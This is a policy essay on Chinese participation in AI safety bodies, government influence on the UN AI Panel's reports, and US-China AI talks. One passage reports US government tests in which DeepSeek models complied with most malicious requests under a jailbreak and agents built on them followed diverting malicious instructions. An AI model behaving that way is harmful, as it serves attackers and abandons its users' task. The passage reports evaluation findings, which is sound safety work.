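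The lack of a counterpart became a weaker explanation in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association held its launch event alongside an AI summit in Paris. The association said on its website that it represented China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad. The consortium's eight listed members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, CAICT and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but not Yi Zeng's Beijing institute. Andrew Yao, one of Bengio's senior advisers, and Xue Lan, who later spoke at Sanders's event, were due to speak at the launch.

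The Network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and said the UK would coordinate the Network. When the Network met in Seoul in 2026, it had the same ten members, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is unclear whether China has ever asked to join.

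### The case for and against admitting China

Supporters of Chinese membership argue that a dangerous AI system could cause harm across borders wherever its developer is based. China has some of the most advanced developers outside the US, and shared testing methods would make it easier to compare their models with American ones. Adan and colleagues also expected wider membership to bring money, staff and different views about what could go wrong.

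The main argument against admitting China to the Network is that the other members would become less open. AI companies voluntarily give some institutes access to unreleased models, and they might stop if the results could reach Chinese competitors. Governments would also hesitate to share tests that touch on national security. And the Network can do some work on Chinese-language safety without China, since its third exercise included tests for fraud and data leaks in Mandarin.

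Adan and colleagues proposed tiered membership as a compromise. Core members would vote and see everything the Network shares. Associate members would join working groups and see selected material, but would not vote. Observers, which could include universities, companies and individual experts, would help with particular projects. China could become an associate member, or some of its institutions could become observers. The British hosts did something similar at Bletchley in 2023, inviting Chinese officials to only some sessions.

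Tiers would work only if members also controlled what each working group received. A Chinese observer in a group on incident reporting would learn little of military value, but one in a group that writes hacking exercises could copy the exercises. The make-up of the Chinese consortium adds to this problem because it includes the Shanghai laboratory, which Adan and colleagues describe as a government-backed institution that supports the Chinese AI industry as well as doing good work on safety. If the laboratory received secret test tasks as a safety body, no one outside China could ensure that its developers never used them. Adan and colleagues advise against sharing unreleased models across the Network, even among existing members.

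### Studying Chinese AI from outside

The US can also learn about Chinese AI without Chinese partners. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi favoured this approach in their May 2025 letter to the Department of Commerce. The following month, the department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made assessing foreign AI systems part of its job.

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. When the evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

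CAISI's evaluators needed no help from DeepSeek and gave it no access to American models. But CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American AI abroad, so its comparisons would be more credible if institutes in other countries repeated them. Chinese developers have since released newer models, and the 2025 figures may not apply to them.

A larger gap in outside testing is that it cannot cover models Chinese companies have not released, or show how companies and regulators respond when something goes wrong. This is the best reason to keep talking as well as testing. RAND argued that regular contact would give Americans better knowledge of their Chinese counterparts and make cooperation easier in a crisis. It also pointed out that all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American policymakers could learn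 from China's experience. China's secrecy laws make frank talk about unreleased models unlikely, but leave much more room to discuss how a published reporting rule works in practice.

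## Political influence on reports, and the US rejection of UN governance of AI

Even if Chinese scientists learned no secrets, they could help Beijing influence a report's contents. A government can try to shape a scientific report at four stages: choosing the experts, setting the questions, drafting the text and approving the summary. The UN's climate panel gives governments a formal role in all four, so its history is a guide to how they use that power.

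### How governments can shape a report

Governments help define the questions that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) examines, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, according to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, but governments approve each summary line by line, so a determined delegation has many chances to object.

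In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on ways to cut emissions. The scientists' draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed emissions rising quickly in some middle-income ones. Several developing countries objected, partly because they feared the grouping would weaken their position in climate negotiations, and the figures were dropped from the summary. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had also cut about three-quarters of the summary's draft text on that subject. He wrote that they removed whatever made any single government uncomfortable. The evidence stayed in the full report, which ministers are less likely to read than the summary.

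The two AI assessments give governments less power than the climate panel does.

| Stage | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experts | Governments appoint the leadership | Governments nominate advisers, who do not control the text | The UN Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly votes on it |
| Setting questions | Governments help to define them | Bengio's team sets the scope | The General Assembly set a broad task; it is unclear how the panel ranks topics |
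| Drafting | Scientists write and governments review | Writers decide the content after comments from advisers | Members write; the panel had published no detailed method by July 2026 |
| Approving the summary | Governments approve every line | No government approval | No published procedure for government approval |

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, attributes the UN AI Panel's lack of detailed rules to a disagreement over government influence. His bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel and a bigger role in nominating experts. Western governments fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should settle its procedures. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the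 rules themselves.

China usually speaks alongside this bloc at the UN, so it probably favoured the looser link too. The compromise left Beijing without a session like the one in Berlin, where its diplomats could strike out a sentence. Its best opportunity to influence the panel was the choice of members. Ukraine described the panel's Russian member as Moscow's nominee, so governments could put candidates forward, but it is not clear whether Beijing nominated Song Haitao or Wang Jian. The telecommunication union helped to review the candidates, so Waltz's concern about Chinese influence there may be relevant, but an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, was running the union at the time.

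Two of the panel's 40 members cannot outvote the rest. They would have more influence if the panel required unanimity, because either could then block a sentence in a report.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

According to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, the panel's founding task is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. A week after the report's release, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that it recorded little disagreement. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found a smooth consensus, qualified only by a note that "no member endorses every point". The note suggests that no member had a veto over the whole text, but readers cannot see who disagreed or about what.

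Tucker and colleagues also found no explanation of how the panel makes decisions when its members disagree, and no declarations of members' interests. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry) but not the amounts or conditions of the funding. China was not among the funders. The researchers stressed that these gaps were not evidence of capture.

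The report's contents show little sign of Chinese influence. It emphasizes the most advanced AI systems and catastrophic risks most, and Tucker and colleagues thought this reflected the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues also complained that the report dwelt on the failings of AI governance instead of building on existing rules, including China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. A report written to please Beijing would probably have praised those rules.

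One theme of the report does fit China's preferences. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the report attributes the gap between rich and poor countries partly to differences in infrastructure, talent and the ability to govern AI. Many developing countries hold the same view, though, and the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

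Outsiders cannot rule out quieter influence, because the published text would not show whether a member had talked colleagues out of a passage on state surveillance, for example. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish records of its deliberations, set a threshold for consensus and print competing views where members disagree. They also wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside. These measures would help expose pressure from companies as well as governments. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, twice the number of Chinese members.

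The panel still has time to adopt such rules before its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

### China's record and its aims at the UN

Hawks base their case on Beijing's past conduct more than on the text of any report. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, set it out in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). They argue that China has repeatedly used cooperation for its own gain:

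- Westinghouse, an American nuclear company, agreed to supply reactor technology to China in 2006. Entities tied to the Chinese government stole its designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.
- China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea but, according to the G7 and other governments, helped oil shipments to evade them.
- It made climate pledges while it continued to build coal plants.
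- It withheld information about COVID-19 in the first weeks of the pandemic.

They predict from this record that Beijing will offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for American technology, sign agreements that slow the US down, and then break them. They also expect it to shape global norms to suit Chinese companies and excuse human-rights abuses.

The record is a good reason to doubt Chinese promises that nobody can check. It is weaker evidence about scientific panels, because the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel don't transfer technology or require promises from China. The COVID example is the most relevant, since an AI risk assessment also depends on what governments and companies disclose. But the danger in that example is that China will withhold information, which it can do just as easily if no Chinese scientist takes part. Only the prediction about norms applies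 directly to the panels.

China has been fairly open about the norms it wants. When the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel, China's representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries get the computers, skills and institutions they need to use AI. He also wanted the panel's work to reflect countries at different stages of development.

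These aims serve China's interests. In a Security Council debate in September 2025, Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a reference to American limits on chip exports. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win goodwill. A UN report that blamed the AI gap on a shortage of chips would help China argue against the export limits.

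Yet many governments besides China's emphasize capacity-building. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026, governments as a group ranked it first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A panel that gave capacity-building more space might be following Beijing, or simply responding to the many governments that asked for it.

### How the US came to vote against the panel

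The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a policy headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". In it, the administration objected that international efforts had been "influenced by Chinese companies attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. The complaint concerned companies' work on technical standards, which differs from scientists' work reviewing evidence.

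A month later, the US did not block the creation of the UN AI Panel. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At the same meeting, the American delegate demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, so she could have done the same with the AI resolution.

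The administration took a harder line in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". CSIS noted that the Action Plan's goal of countering China could have led the US to seek leadership in international bodies, whereas Kratsios wanted to reduce their role. The next day the US stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting of governments that the panel's reports are meant to inform.

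The US forced a recorded vote on the panel's members in February 2026. Only the US and Paraguay voted against, and most American allies voted in favour. American diplomats gave four reasons.

Two of the US objections, sovereignty and the UN's mandate, had nothing to do with China. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. This objection is weak against the panel, which only summarises research. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN information office UNRIC, makes clear that the panel cannot set rules or enforce standards. The objection is stronger against the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy.

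The third reason, the Associated Press reported, was the UN's "non-transparent way" of choosing the members. This was a fair point, and some supporters of the panel had related worries. The UK voted for the list but urged members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

Only the fourth reason, Lauren Lovelace's warning about authoritarian regimes, directly concerns China. Neither Song nor Wang appears by name in the published accounts of her objections. She objected to the institution, and a different pair of Chinese experts would presumably not have changed her vote.

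Ukraine made a more specific objection to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Other governments could check that claim, and Neznamov could answer it. American officials could have made a similar case about Song's and Wang's links to the Chinese state, if they had evidence that those links would affect the two men's work.

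### Does American absence help China?

Critics usually reply to the administration that its absence gives China more influence. CSIS argued that the American rejection added to a "leadership vacuum" that China seemed ready to fill. In July 2026, China launched its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

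This reply is only partly convincing for the panel's reports. The two American members kept their seats despite their government's vote, and no government has a published right to edit the text. If the panel ever adopted the IPCC's approval process, its absence would put the United States at a disadvantage, since other governments could settle the wording without hearing an American objection. The United States already has that disadvantage in the Global Dialogue, where governments negotiate with each other. CSIS pointed out, however, that the dialogue matters less without the leading AI power, so any influence China gains there also matters less.

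The US has still taken some part in UN discussions of AI. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke at the first Global Dialogue session in Geneva in July 2026. A month earlier, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had said that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks and deepfakes.

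### Direct talks with Beijing

While opposing UN governance, the administration opened its own talks with China. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, so any understanding on AI was informal. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the two countries were discussing protections for the most powerful models. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he added that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He wanted to base the protections on American practices and values and then spread them worldwide.

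Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first formal exchange in New York in September. The US proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. On 22 September, the same week China confirmed the exchange, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses the term "AI". More seriously, Berkowitz noted that neither side had said which incidents would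 count or what it would tell the other.

The next exchange was due in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

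Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work. No public report of a separate November session of the dialogue had appeared by early December. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

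The administration's two policies are consistent on sovereignty, because in direct talks the US decides what to share and can walk out, and no majority of other countries can outvote it. They are harder to reconcile on security. Advice on testing unreleased models could be more sensitive than anything in a review of published research, although general advice on how to organise tests would reveal little. Direct talks do remove one worry about Chinese scientists, because everyone knows the Chinese participants represent Beijing.

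The talks are also an early test of de la Bruyère and Picarsic's prediction that China would seek technology in return for cooperation on safety. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But the Commerce Department tightened the controls further in November, and Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. If Beijing was trying to make that trade, it had not succeeded by then.

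Some Democrats want scientists to take part as well. On 18 September three senior members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and 26 colleagues wrote to Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Their requests included shared safety standards, a crisis channel and dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). The governments announced a channel a week later, but the published AI passages of their agreement do not mention contact between researchers. In November James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued that neither Beijing nor Washington wants rogue AI agents to attack its water systems (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026).

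Hawks had objected to this kind of contact even before the letter. Michael Sobolik's criticism of Bernie Sanders's event in April would apply equally to the researchers' dialogue. De la Bruyère and Picarsic would want China to earn cooperation first. But the Democrats asked for conversation rather than joint tests, and the researchers could keep to low-risk subjects such as regulation.
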